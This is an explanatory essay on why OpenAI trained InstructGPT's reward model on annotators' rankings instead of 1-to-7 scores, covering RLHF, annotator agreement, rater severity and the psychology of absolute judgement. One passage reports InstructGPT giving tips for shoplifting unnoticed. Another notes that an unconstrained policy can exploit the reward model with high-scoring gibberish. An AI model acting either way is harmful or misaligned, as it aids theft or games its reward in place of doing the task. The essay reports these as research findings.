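# Why InstructGPT used human rankings rather than absolute scores

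## How human judgements train a language model

InstructGPT is a family of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2022. A language model is a program that predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. It writes whole sentences by repeating this prediction. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which had learned from a broad collection of internet text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and judged which of the models' texts were better, and OpenAI used their work to train GPT-3 further. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that the contractors preferred the output of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to that of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

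To train InstructGPT, OpenAI paid people, called annotators, to rank a model's responses to the same request, or prompt, from best to worst. OpenAI then trained on the rankings. The obvious alternative is to give each response a score, as a teacher grades an essay.

### Why good text has no formula

GPT-3 was originally trained with a formula that gave it a better score the more probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. But predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from doing what a user asks. The formula also doesn't separate serious mistakes from trivial ones. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) pointed out that when a model learns by imitating human text, an invented fact and a slightly odd synonym count as the same kind of error.

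Researchers had tried to write formulas for quality. Two well-known ones, ROUGE for summaries and BLEU for translations, measure how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text written by a human. Suppose someone asks how to stop sliced apples from going brown, and the reference answer is "brush the slices with lemon juice". Measures like these would give a high score to "never brush the slices with lemon juice", which says the opposite, and a low score to "dip them in salted water", which is sound advice but shares no words with the reference. Stiennon and colleagues called such measures "rough proxies" for quality, and found that people preferred summaries optimised for a learned model of human preferences to summaries optimised for ROUGE.

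A more sophisticated formula would have the same problem, because what counts as good depends on the task. Hugging Face's 2022 explainer, *Illustrating Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF)*, gives the examples of a story, which should be creative, an informative passage, which should be true, and a piece of code, which should run. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had already described a similar difficulty in robotics, where it is hard to define a properly scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings. People can recognise a well-scrambled egg when they see one, and that is all the paper's method requires of them.

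### Why people cannot mark every response

In reinforcement learning, a system takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system so that actions with high rewards become more likely. The system being trained is called the policy. For InstructGPT, the policy is the language model, and an action is a whole response to a prompt.

The most direct method is for a person to supply the reward each time, but Christiano and colleagues, who worked with Atari games and simulated robots, judged this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice. The scale is similar for language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used 2 million training episodes, each with one prompt and one response, and between 5,000 and 60,000 human judgements. At one minute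 per response, marking all 2 million would take one person about 33,000 hours, or more than sixteen years of full-time work.

InstructGPT's training runs were shorter, at 256,000 episodes each. By the same calculation, a team of 40 could mark one run in about three weeks. But each new run, with a larger model or a changed setting, produces new responses that also need marking, and OpenAI trained models of three sizes in more than one variant. The algorithm also updates the policy after every batch of 512 responses, so training would stop about 500 times per run while annotators marked the latest batch.

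A reward model avoids this problem. It is a second model, trained on a limited number of human judgements, that assigns a single number, the scalar reward, to any prompt and response. This reward replaces the annotator's judgement during reinforcement learning. Ziegler and colleagues tested how few judgements were needed by replacing the humans with a classifier that recognises positive reviews, whose preferences they knew exactly. With 20,000 to 60,000 of the classifier's answers, they could train a policy nearly as well as with unlimited access to its scores. Unlike real annotators, however, the classifier never gave contradictory answers. Even at this reduced scale, collecting human judgements remains the costly part, and *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) still describes data collection as a "critical bottleneck".

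### The three steps

Training starts with imitation. Annotators write good responses to a set of prompts, and ordinary next-token training on these examples teaches the model to respond similarly. InstructGPT had about 13,000 such prompts, some from annotators and some from OpenAI's customers. Imitation produces a usable assistant, but good examples are slow to write, and the model also learns to reproduce the mediocre ones. Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that judging is easier than writing, for both people and models. This is a large part of the reason for the next step.

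The next step is to train the reward model. The imitation-trained model produces several responses to the same prompt, and annotators judge them. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this step. The reward model is a language model whose last layer has been changed to output a single number instead of probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts its parameters until the responses that annotators preferred tend to get higher numbers.

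Then the policy trains against the reward model. It starts as a copy of the imitation-trained model and receives prompts without human labels, about 31,000 different ones for InstructGPT. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) shifts the policy's probabilities towards responses that score higher. The reward model was trained on only certain kinds of text, and its scores may be unreliable outside that range, so an unconstrained policy can end up producing gibberish with a high reward. OpenAI therefore reduced the reward by a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from its starting point.

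The second and third steps can be repeated with new human judgements of the improved policy's responses. In practice, most of InstructGPT's comparison data came from models that had been trained only by imitation.

### Ways to ask for a judgement

In the second step, everything the reward model learns about quality comes from annotators' answers to the questions they were asked. In another example based on the apple question, one annotator uses different formats to judge four invented responses.

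| Response | Absolute score (1–7) | Comparisons | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. "Toss the slices in water with a little lemon juice, then drain them. They will stay pale for a few hours." | 6 | better than B, C and D | 1 |
| B. "Lemon juice." | 5 | better than C and D | 2 |
| C. "Cut apples turn brown because an enzyme in the flesh reacts with oxygen." | 2 | better than D | 3 |
| D. "Leave the slices uncovered in a sunny spot." | 1 | better than none | 4 |

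An absolute score, or rating, is a number on a fixed scale that an annotator can give to one response without seeing any others. A comparison is a judgement of which of two responses to the same prompt is better, and a ranking puts several responses in order from best to worst. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) groups comparisons and rankings together as comparative feedback. This makes sense because every ranking can be broken down into comparisons. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, and a ranking of *n* responses gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Separate comparisons do not always form a ranking, however, because an annotator who judges the pairs one at a time may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ziegler and colleagues asked annotators only to pick the best of four responses, which settles three of the six pairs but leaves the order of the other three responses unknown.

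A relative judgement can be recorded as a number. Many interfaces show annotators two responses and ask for a number from 1 ("A is much better") to 5 ("B is much better"). Lambert classes this as a relative judgement because the number compares the two responses and does not score either one separately.

Ordinal data give only an order, such as the finishing order of a race. Cardinal data also show the size of the differences, as finishing times do. In the table, the scores put B just below A and far above C, but the ranks show only that B comes between them. B would still rank second if it were barely better than C. Ranks can be worked out from scores, except where scores tie, but scores can't be worked out from ranks.

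Scores in principle contain more information than rankings, but some of the extra detail is spurious if annotators don't use the scale consistently. The step from 1 to 2 should represent the same difference in quality as the step from 5 to 6, and a 5 given on Monday should mean the same as a 5 given on Friday.

Rankings are also limited, because they show how responses compare but not whether any of them is good. Without A and B in the table, C would rank first even though it never answers the question. Lambert similarly points out that, in preference data generally, the response an annotator chose may still be wrong if the alternatives were worse.

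### How often annotators agree

A common way to check such judgements is to give two people the same items and count how often their answers match. This percentage agreement means little unless it is compared with the agreement expected from guessing. If two people guess and every option is equally likely, they will agree 50% of the time on a two-way choice, 25% of the time with four options, and about 14% of the time on a seven-point scale, counting only exact matches.

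The measured agreement therefore depends on the format, even when opinions stay the same. If a second annotator ranks the apple responses A, C, B, D because she values C's explanation over B's two-word answer, the two annotators agree on five of the six pairs, or 83%. They also agree on which response is best, but not on the full order.

OpenAI's agreement figures depend partly on how many options the judges had. Ziegler and his co-authors agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing among four options, while Stiennon and colleagues reported 73% agreement between researchers on two-way comparisons. These results are about equally far above chance, since each covers a little under half the distance from chance level (25% and 50% respectively) to perfect agreement. Agreement between hired annotators and researchers did rise, both in raw terms and relative to chance, from 38% on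 sentiment choices and 46% on summaries in 2019 to 77% on comparisons in 2020, after closer training and supervision.

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the annotators who supplied the training data and 77.3% among a separate group who did not. They compared these figures with the 73% from the summarisation work, so the figures probably also refer to pairs, with a chance level near 50%. If so, two trained annotators following the same instructions disagreed on roughly one pair in four. When tested on annotators whose judgements were not used in its training, the reward model predicted the preferred response 69.6% of the time. This is not far below the rate at which annotators agreed with one another, though it would be a poor result if each pair had an undisputed right answer.

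Agreement among annotators is evidence only of consistency. Ziegler and colleagues ended up with summarisers that mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and suspected that some annotators were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy. Annotators who share such a shortcut will agree closely.

### Reinforcement learning needs a number

The policy in the third step maximises its average reward over many prompts and responses, and a ranking cannot be averaged. Suppose a policy always answers the apple question with B, and changing its parameters would make it answer with A half the time and C the other half. With the scores in the table, the change would lower the average from 5 to 4. If the annotator had given B a 3, the ranking would have been the same, but the change would have raised the average from 3 to 4. Whether to make the change therefore depends on how far apart the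 responses' scores are, which the ranking does not show.

InstructGPT's annotators scored each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality before ranking the set. OpenAI nevertheless trained the reward model on the rankings, using a statistical formula to convert them into numbers. The usual explanation, which Hugging Face's explainer repeats, is that people's values differ and their scores are "uncalibrated and noisy".

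## What InstructGPT's annotators did and what reasons were given

In the InstructGPT paper, Ouyang and colleagues say they had annotators rank several responses at once for speed, and they otherwise follow the method of two earlier OpenAI projects. They do not argue that absolute scores are too noisy to train on. The case against absolute scores goes back at least to 2017, in research using short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games.

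### Choosing and instructing the annotators

OpenAI found its contractors through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Candidates took a screening test in which they flagged sensitive text, ranked several responses to the same prompt and wrote answers to delicate requests. They also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI looked for roughly 75% agreement with its own researchers on the flags and rankings. The researchers scored each written answer from 1 to 7 and looked for an average of about 6. So OpenAI relied partly on absolute scores to choose the people who would rank responses.

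The annotators who passed this test agreed with one another less often than an unscreened group did, although screening might be expected to raise agreement. OpenAI hired the unscreened group through the same companies and did not use its work as training data. The screened group agreed 72.6% of the time and the unscreened group 77.3%, with margins of error of 1.5 and 1.3 points, which are too small to account for the gap. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain it, but the two groups may have judged different material.

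Both figures must come from a limited part of the data, because most comparisons had only one annotator. OpenAI did this to save money, and acknowledges in the paper that repeated judgements could have helped identify where annotators disagree. When a single annotator ranks a set of responses, her ranking goes into the training data as the correct order, even if a colleague would have reversed some of the pairs.

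Of the 33,207 prompts used to train the reward model, annotators wrote 6,623 and OpenAI's customers supplied 26,584. Half of the prompts were no longer than 64 tokens, or a few sentences, though a request for a summary could include a whole article. Annotators had to work out from the text alone what the customer wanted, and they skipped prompts that were too unclear.

OpenAI told the annotators to look for responses that were helpful, truthful and harmless. When these aims conflicted, annotators were to put helpfulness first while producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same two responses could therefore be ranked in opposite orders under the two sets of instructions. When someone asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, InstructGPT offers several tips, and Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the priority on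 helpfulness in the training data.

In the final evaluations, annotators were to favour the more truthful and harmless of two responses in most cases. They could favour the more helpful one only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law or loans. In borderline cases, they asked themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. If two responses were about equally helpful but had different faults, annotators ranked the one more likely to harm the user lower. If the task did not make clear which one that was, they marked a tie.

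### Scores first, then a ranking

All the annotators used the same interface, which had two screens. The first showed the prompt beside a single response. For every response to the prompt, the annotator gave a score from 1 to 7 and then answered yes/no questions, such as whether the response failed to follow the instruction, contained violent content, gave harmful advice or expressed a moral judgement.

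On the second screen, the annotator saw the responses together and sorted them into ranked slots. In the example that Ouyang and colleagues print, where the task is to summarise a news article, the slots run from "Rank 1 (best)" to "Rank 5 (worst)". OpenAI encouraged ties when two responses seemed about equally good.

Before training, OpenAI removed the tied pairs. If the annotator of the apple responses had tied B and C, her ranking would have contributed five pairs instead of six. The reward model would have learned how B and C each compared with A and D, but would have had no direct evidence that B and C were about equal. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had kept ties. When an annotator marked two clips as equally good, the answer counted as half a vote for each in the training data, which pushed the two predicted rewards closer together. The researchers discarded only the pairs that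 annotators said they could not compare.

InstructGPT's annotators ranked 4 to 9 responses per prompt, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Over all the training prompts, that makes between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before OpenAI removed ties.

Annotators read and graded every response before ranking them, so an annotator who had given one response a 6 and another a 4 would probably rank them in that order. Scoring first may have made the rankings more careful or carried mistakes in the scores over into the ranks. To find out, OpenAI would have needed a second group of annotators who only ranked.

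### How OpenAI used the scores

OpenAI used the 1-to-7 scores to compare and choose between trained models, so absolute scores did influence the finished InstructGPT, though not through the reward. It trained versions with different learning rates (the step size of each training update) and kept those whose responses received the highest human scores. It also examined the scores at different strengths of the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. Scores were poor with no penalty and with a coefficient of 2, and best at around 0.01 to 0.02.

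The models' average scores largely matched annotators' stated preferences between the models' responses. This is only mildly reassuring, because a reward model has to learn from individual scores, which can be unreliable even when an average over many prompts is reliable.

The yes/no answers gave OpenAI information that a ranking could not, such as how often a model made up information. On tasks where a response should use only what the prompt contains, such as summarising, the rate was 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3.

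Early in the project, OpenAI dropped one of these questions, whether a response was potentially harmful, because annotators had to speculate too much about how people would use the text. It replaced the question with narrower ones. OpenAI gave up on this absolute judgement because annotators lacked context. Ouyang and colleagues do not cite differences in how annotators used a scale as a reason.

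Since all the annotators used the same interface, OpenAI probably had scores for many of the responses on which it trained the reward model. It did not report training a second reward model on those scores, so InstructGPT provides no direct test of rankings against scores.

### Speed, and a format taken over from earlier work

Ouyang and colleagues say they showed annotators 4 to 9 responses at a time "to speed up comparison collection". Stiennon and colleagues had shown their annotators pairs of summaries, and a longer list yields more comparisons from one reading of the prompt. Speed is a reason to prefer rankings to separate pairs, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI preferred rankings to scores, because InstructGPT's annotators ranked the responses in addition to scoring them.

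*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, describes comparisons as "not necessarily the most efficient way of providing an alignment signal". It suggests that annotators could instead edit responses or criticise them in writing. Absolute scores are not among the alternatives it names. The paper also calls for more study of how instructions and interface designs affect annotators' answers.

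InstructGPT largely inherited its use of rankings from two earlier OpenAI projects on language, which built on the 2017 work with robots and games. Researchers asked annotators a different question in each project, and for a different reason.

| Work | What annotators saw | Judgement used for training | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long | The better clip, or "equally good" | People compare more consistently than they score |
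| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Four continuations or summaries of a text | The best of the four | Consistency, and less reading per response |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two summaries of a Reddit post | The better summary | Support from other recent work |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | 4 to 9 responses to a prompt | A ranking, with ties removed | Faster collection of comparisons |

### The consistency argument

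Christiano and colleagues say they asked for comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to give them consistent absolute scores. The difference was most noticeable on the simulated robotics tasks and on new behaviours with no reward formula, such as a robot doing backflips. A person watching one attempt has no obvious unit for how good it is, but can often tell which of two attempts came closer to a flip. The contractors needed only 3 to 5 seconds for an average pair.

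The paper presents this as an observation, without figures. It does not report how much one person's scores varied over time or how much scores differed between people, so readers cannot tell how large the advantage was.

Their experiments also show that human comparisons contain errors. They trained some systems on human comparisons and others on comparisons from a program that knew the true reward and made no mistakes. On the Atari games, training on human comparisons often worked about as well as training on 40% fewer comparisons from the program. They suggest several possible causes for the difference, including labelling mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and contractors who worked at uneven rates. When they fitted the reward model, they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right choice is.

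### A test with perfect scores

The same paper contains an experiment that appears to test comparisons against scores. In one condition, the program compared pairs of clips, and the researchers fitted a reward model to its choices. In the other, the program gave each clip's true total reward, and they fitted the reward model to those numbers by reducing the squared difference between predicted and true totals. They then trained policies with each reward model and measured how well the policies did on the actual task.

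On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better than the true totals, even though the totals contain more information. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably because the rewards varied greatly in size, which made the totals hard to fit.

For example, suppose three clips have true totals of 1, 2 and 400. A reward model that predicts 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second has them in the wrong order, but its total squared error on them is only 2. If it predicts 360 for the third clip, the squared error is 1,600, although the clip is still clearly ranked the best. Training would mostly correct the third prediction and do very little to fix the order of the other two. With comparisons, the mistake over the first two clips would count in full, and the prediction of 360 would add almost nothing to the loss.

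On the Atari games, the researchers clipped the rewards so that the reward model in effect predicted only whether a reward was positive or negative. This removed the problem of scale, and comparisons no longer had an advantage. Comparisons and scores gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better.

Neither condition used human judgement, so the experiment doesn't show whether people's scores are too inconsistent to use. On the robotics tasks, comparisons did better than scores that had no noise. The reason they did better also applies only weakly to InstructGPT. On a scale from 1 to 7, two scores can differ by at most 6 points, so no single response can dominate training as the clip worth 400 does. The experiment supports a more modest claim, that a reward model can learn enough from comparisons to train a good policy, even though comparisons don't record how large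 the differences are.

### From robots to language

Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models and gave their reason for avoiding scores in a footnote. In early experiments, they found that people struggled to make consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute number. Their material was text, so their case is closer to InstructGPT's than the robot clips are. Their objection is also narrower, because people who cannot reliably tell a 5 from a 6 may still be able to sort responses into good, passable and bad. The footnote does not rule out a coarse scale. As in 2017, the paper gives no measurements.

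According to the footnote, comparisons were "almost as useful" as numbers in experiments on artificial tasks. The authors evidently accepted this apparently small loss in return for judgements that people could give more consistently.

Ziegler and colleagues had annotators choose among four responses for much the same reason later given for InstructGPT. An annotator has to read and understand the prompt before judging anything, and showing four responses spreads that effort over more material. But choosing among four was hard. They report considerable disagreement even between people who understood the task in the same way and were trying to be consistent, especially when the responses were similar, as they usually were because the responses in a set often came from the same policy. To monitor this disagreement, they sent 5% of the questions to five annotators each.

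Stiennon and colleagues returned to pairwise comparisons. They discussed the choice between comparisons and scores only in a footnote, which refers to recent work in support of comparisons. They put more effort into the annotators, giving them detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and regular feedback on performance.

Two years before InstructGPT, OpenAI was already using comparisons for training and scores for evaluation when training models to summarize. Annotators rated summaries from 1 to 7 on coverage of the important information, accuracy, readability and overall quality. Summaries from the largest model trained on human feedback got the top overall score 45% of the time, compared with 23% for summaries written by Reddit users.

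Paul Christiano co-wrote all four papers, which helps to explain why the format carried over from one project to the next. It also means the 2017 and 2019 observations about consistency are not independent. Neither observation comes with data that an outsider could check.

### The explanation that became common

Hugging Face published its explainer in December 2022, after InstructGPT and shortly after ChatGPT's release. It is a general guide to RLHF for a wide audience and does not claim to report OpenAI's reasons. It describes scores as "uncalibrated and noisy" and says that rankings give a much better dataset, but it cites no experiment for either claim.

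Hugging Face also gives a different cause from the one in OpenAI's papers. Christiano and colleagues and Ziegler and colleagues had written about how hard it is to give consistent numbers, which can affect even a person whose values never change. Hugging Face blames differences in values between people, but people with different values will also rank differently, as the two annotators of the apple responses did. If rankings are less noisy than scores, the improvement has to come from the other problem Hugging Face mentions, the calibration of the scale.

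## What makes a score noisy, and what a comparison removes

Noise is the part of a measurement that does not come from the thing being measured. When an annotator gives a response a 5, the score depends on the response, but also on how demanding she is, how much of the scale she tends to use and what she has just read. A comparison completely removes some of these influences and does not affect others.

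### The parts of a score

A simple formula separates them:

*score = severity + scale use × perceived quality + drift + random error*

Severity is a fixed number of points an annotator adds to every score, negative if she is strict and positive if she is lenient. Scale use is how far apart she places responses of different quality. One annotator gives almost everything a 4 or a 5, while another gives many 1s and 7s. Drift is a change in her scoring as she works, for example if she becomes stricter through the afternoon or scores a mediocre response highly after a run of bad ones. Random error is variation that would occur even if she scored the same response again in the same circumstances, for example because she misread a sentence or could not decide between a 4 and a 5.

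Real disagreement about what is good affects a different term in the formula, perceived quality. If one annotator values brevity and another values detail, they perceive different quality in the same response, and both may report it accurately. Severity shifts all of an annotator's scores by the same amount, so it never changes how she ranks responses, but a difference in values can lead two annotators to rank them differently. Asking each annotator to judge the same responses repeatedly separates real disagreement from random error, because only random error averages out.

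Researchers who study examinations have modelled examiners in a similar way for decades. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), one of the most widely used models for this purpose is the many-facet Rasch model, which dates from 1989. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a version of it to scores that people and language models gave to summaries:

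*log (P(c + 1) / P(c)) = θ − ρ − δ − τ*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds that a rater gives the score *c* + 1 rather than *c*. On the right, θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the rater, δ is how hard it is to score well on the aspect being rated, and τ is how hard it is to get from *c* to *c* + 1. If the right side is zero, the two scores are equally likely. A rater one unit more severe lowers the odds to about 0.37 to 1, which means giving the higher of the two scores only 27% of the time when choosing between them. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same kind of model to hate speech, where a more severe rater is less likely to say that a comment has hateful features.

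The standard model treats a rater's severity as constant. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* lists reasons to doubt this: a rater may be harder on some people than on others, may change during a session, and may judge a piece of work in light of the ones before it.

Even experts can differ widely in severity and scale use. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to score paintings from 1 to 5. The specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One specialist gave a 1 or a 5 only 10% of the time, and another did so 81% of the time. The specialists worked in three panels of five, and each panel scored a different set of 50 paintings, so the paintings may account for some of the spread. But these differences remained even though every specialist had studied reference paintings for each score level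 and could look at them again while scoring.

### A strict and a lenient annotator

Suppose a model writes four responses, A to D, to a request for a short condolence note. Two annotators agree on how good each response is, but when they score from 1 to 10, the strict one takes off 2 points and the lenient one adds 2. To save money, the strict annotator scores only A and B, and the lenient one scores only C and D.

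| Response | Perceived quality | Strict annotator would give | Lenient annotator would give | Score collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

Both annotators would rank the responses A, B, C, D, but the pooled scores order them C, D, A, B. This gets four of the six pairs wrong, even though the annotators agree about quality and neither misread anything.

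Over thousands of prompts, a reward model could average out these differences if strict and lenient annotators scored similar responses. But it would need more data to do so, because it would be trained on the 4 and the 6 without any record of who gave them.

### What cancels

Now suppose that one annotator judges both A and B. Subtracting one score from the other gives:

*difference = scale use × (perceived quality of A − perceived quality of B) + change in drift + difference in random errors*

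Severity affects both scores equally, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The strict annotator's difference is 4 − 3 and the lenient annotator's is 8 − 7, so both are 1. Drift nearly cancels if an annotator judges the two responses within a few minutes of each other. Scale use still affects the size of the difference but not which response comes out ahead, so it doesn't matter when only the order counts.

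The order also stays the same when reviewers use the scale in ways the formula leaves out. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine two reviewers who score from 0 to 1. The first reviewer's 0.2 means the same as the second's 0.1, but the first's 0.3 means the same as the second's 0.9. No single multiplier converts one scale into the other. But as long as each reviewer gives better work a higher score, both will rank the same work in the same order.

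Random error does not cancel in a comparison. If a labeler compared two responses by privately scoring each and subtracting, the result would contain the errors of both scores. Suppose each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The labeler would then put two responses in the wrong order about 2% of the time if their true quality differed by 3 points, and about 24% of the time if it differed by 1 point. Comparisons are therefore least reliable when the responses are similar in quality.

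The cancellation also requires the same person to judge both responses. If the strict annotator compares A with B and the lenient one compares C with D, even correct answers don't show whether A is better than C. In *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) state that comparisons can place a set of items on one scale only if a chain of compared pairs connects them all. Even then, the scale has no fixed zero, because adding the same amount to every item's quality doesn't change the predicted comparisons. InstructGPT met the condition within each prompt because one annotator ranked all the responses.

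### Whether differing values cancel

Hugging Face explains that scores are noisy because people's values differ, which fits the formula badly. Differing values are part of perceived quality, and perceived quality is what a comparison measures.

Suppose the lenient annotator in the example thinks a condolence note should be plain, and finds A flowery. She now perceives a quality of 3.5 in A instead of 6, which puts it between C and D. She ranks the responses B, C, A, D, while the strict annotator still ranks them A, B, C, D, so they disagree on two of the six pairs, A against B and A against C. Neither asking for ranks nor correcting her scores for leniency would reduce this disagreement.

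The explanation works better if "values" includes standards. Two people may agree that one essay is better than another but disagree about whether the better one deserves a 5 or a 7, because one of them expects more of an essay. A comparison removes this kind of difference. It doesn't remove differences in the values that matter most for training a language model, such as how to weigh helpfulness against possible harm, because those often change which response an annotator prefers.

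### Side by side, and numbers or order

People who contrast scores with comparisons usually change both whether the annotator sees responses alone or side by side and whether she scores or ranks them.

| | The annotator gives numbers | The annotator gives an order |
|---|---|---|
| Responses seen one at a time | A separate score for each response | No direct equivalent, though scores imply an order |
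| Responses seen side by side | Scores for the whole set, or one number for the gap between two responses | A comparison or ranking |

Having one annotator score the responses side by side also removes the severity problem. The strict annotator would score the four condolence notes 4, 3, 2, 1 and the lenient one 8, 7, 6, 5. Both sets give the right order and the right gaps, so anyone who uses only the differences can ignore severity. But the scores are still limited by the end of the scale. InstructGPT's scale runs from 1 to 7, so the lenient annotator couldn't give an 8 and would have to score A and B the same, although she could still rank them.

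Shah and colleagues also give a formula for an annotator's numerical estimate of the gap between two items. The estimate equals the difference in quality plus a random error. The formula has no term for the annotator's severity, although annotators may still differ in how readily they call one response "much better" than another.

The same annotator scored every response to a given InstructGPT prompt, so her severity cancelled out of the differences between her scores. Severity is a good reason not to pool raw scores from different annotators, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would prefer an annotator's ranking to the differences between her own scores. There would have to be another reason, such as people making smaller random errors when they see the responses together.

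The painting study offers some evidence for this. Zhao and colleagues had the same specialists compare the paintings in pairs two days after scoring them. For each pair, they worked out which painting each specialist had scored higher, or whether the scores were tied, and then measured agreement between specialists under both methods. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.306 for the choices implied by scores and 0.373 for the direct comparisons. All five specialists gave the same answer on 28.7% of pairs when it was inferred from their scores and on 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly.

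Severity cannot explain this gap, because each implied choice came from two scores by one person. The coarse five-point scale may explain part of it, since it forces ties between paintings that a specialist can tell apart. Drift and random error between scores may also contribute. The specialists had also seen the paintings before they compared them, which could have made their later judgements more consistent. The study doesn't separate these causes, because its two formats differed both in what the specialists saw and in how they answered. The comparisons also took about 108 hours of the specialists' time, against 7 for the scores, mainly because there were many more comparisons.

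### Correcting the scores instead

When annotators use the scale differently, a researcher can try to correct their scores before pooling them. The usual method is to standardise each annotator's scores by subtracting her average and dividing by her standard deviation, a measure of how widely her scores spread. A standardised score of +1 then means that she rated the response one standard deviation above her average, whether she is strict or lenient.

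In the condolence example, the strict annotator's 4 and 3 become +1 and −1, as do the lenient annotator's 6 and 5. Of the four wrong pairs, standardising corrects A against D, turns A against C and B against D into ties, and leaves B below C. The strict annotator happened to receive the two better responses, and standardising removes that difference in quality as if it were a difference in severity.

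Larger samples make such accidents less important. If the work was evenly shared, each of InstructGPT's 40 or so annotators ranked responses to about 830 training prompts and may have given between 3,300 and 7,500 scores. If prompts were assigned at random, that is plenty to estimate each annotator's average and spread. Standardising would still not correct for drift within a session or for differences in annotators' values. If some annotators mainly received harder prompts or output from weaker models, it would again remove real differences in quality.

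Wang and Shah also object that people's scales often differ in more complicated ways than a shift and a stretch can correct, and that many projects have only a few scores from each person. They quote John Langford, who ran the reviewing for a large machine-learning conference in 2012 and "generally found it significantly harmful" to normalise reviewers' scores.

A many-facet Rasch model goes further than standardising, since it estimates severity and quality together. This requires several annotators to judge the same responses. If an annotator shares no responses with anyone else, raising both her estimated severity and the estimated quality of everything she judged by one unit leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so there is no way to tell from the data which estimates are right. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons had only one annotator, so to use this model OpenAI would have had to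 pay for overlapping work or assume that everyone received equally good responses.

Uncorrected scores from different people can contain information beyond each person's ranking. Wang and Shah prove this for two items randomly assigned to two reviewers, one each. A reviewer who sees only one item has nothing to rank it against, so anyone relying on rankings has to guess which item is better and will be right half the time. Always choosing the higher-scored item does no better than guessing in the worst case. Wang and Shah instead propose choosing the higher-scored item with a probability that rises with the gap between the scores, which does better than guessing however badly the reviewers are calibrated.

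Responses A and C show why. If the strict annotator gets A, then A scores 4 and C scores 6, a gap of 2 in the wrong direction. If the lenient annotator gets A, then A scores 8 and C scores 2, a gap of 6 in the right direction. One version of the rule picks the higher-scored response 83% of the time when the gap is 2 and 93% of the time when it is 6. It therefore picks A 17% of the time in the first case and 93% in the second, or 55% on average. This is a small improvement on 50%, and it assumes that each annotator's scores match her own preferences. Wang and Shah note that this may not hold for paid online workers who spend very little time on each question, and that such workers often find ranking easier and faster.

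### The psychology of absolute judgement

Scores would be more dependable if people could keep a stable scale in mind. Psychologists have tested whether people can do this with simple stimuli such as tones, for which the experimenter knows the right answer. In an absolute identification task, each tone in a set has a number, usually its rank from lowest to highest, and participants hear one tone at a time and try to give its number.

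*Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) recounts a puzzle about such tasks that the psychologist George Miller drew attention to in 1956. People who can easily tell two tones apart make many mistakes when identifying the same tones within a larger set. They can identify only a handful without error, and similar limits apply to loudness, taste, length and colour. Once neighbouring tones are easy to tell apart, spacing them more widely hardly helps, which suggests the difficulty lies in judgement rather than hearing.

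Stewart and colleagues tested 120 students with sets of six, eight or ten tones. Each student heard 840 tones and saw the correct number after every answer. The students' answers conveyed no more information about which tone they had heard when the set was larger. Their answers were also biased towards the previous tone, and slightly away from earlier ones. But they were very good at comparing each tone with the one before, and got the direction of the change wrong in only 1.2% of responses. With sets of ten, they identified a tone correctly more than 98% of the time when it was the same as the previous one.

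Stewart and colleagues propose that people identify each tone by comparing it with the last one. If the last tone was number 4 and the new one sounds two steps higher, the listener answers 6. To test this, they gave 19 people false feedback on 5% of trials, naming a tone one step away from the correct one. The next answer moved in the same direction by an average of 0.57 of a step. Under a pure version of the theory, it would have moved a whole step, and they suggest that people also remember something of the tones before the last one.

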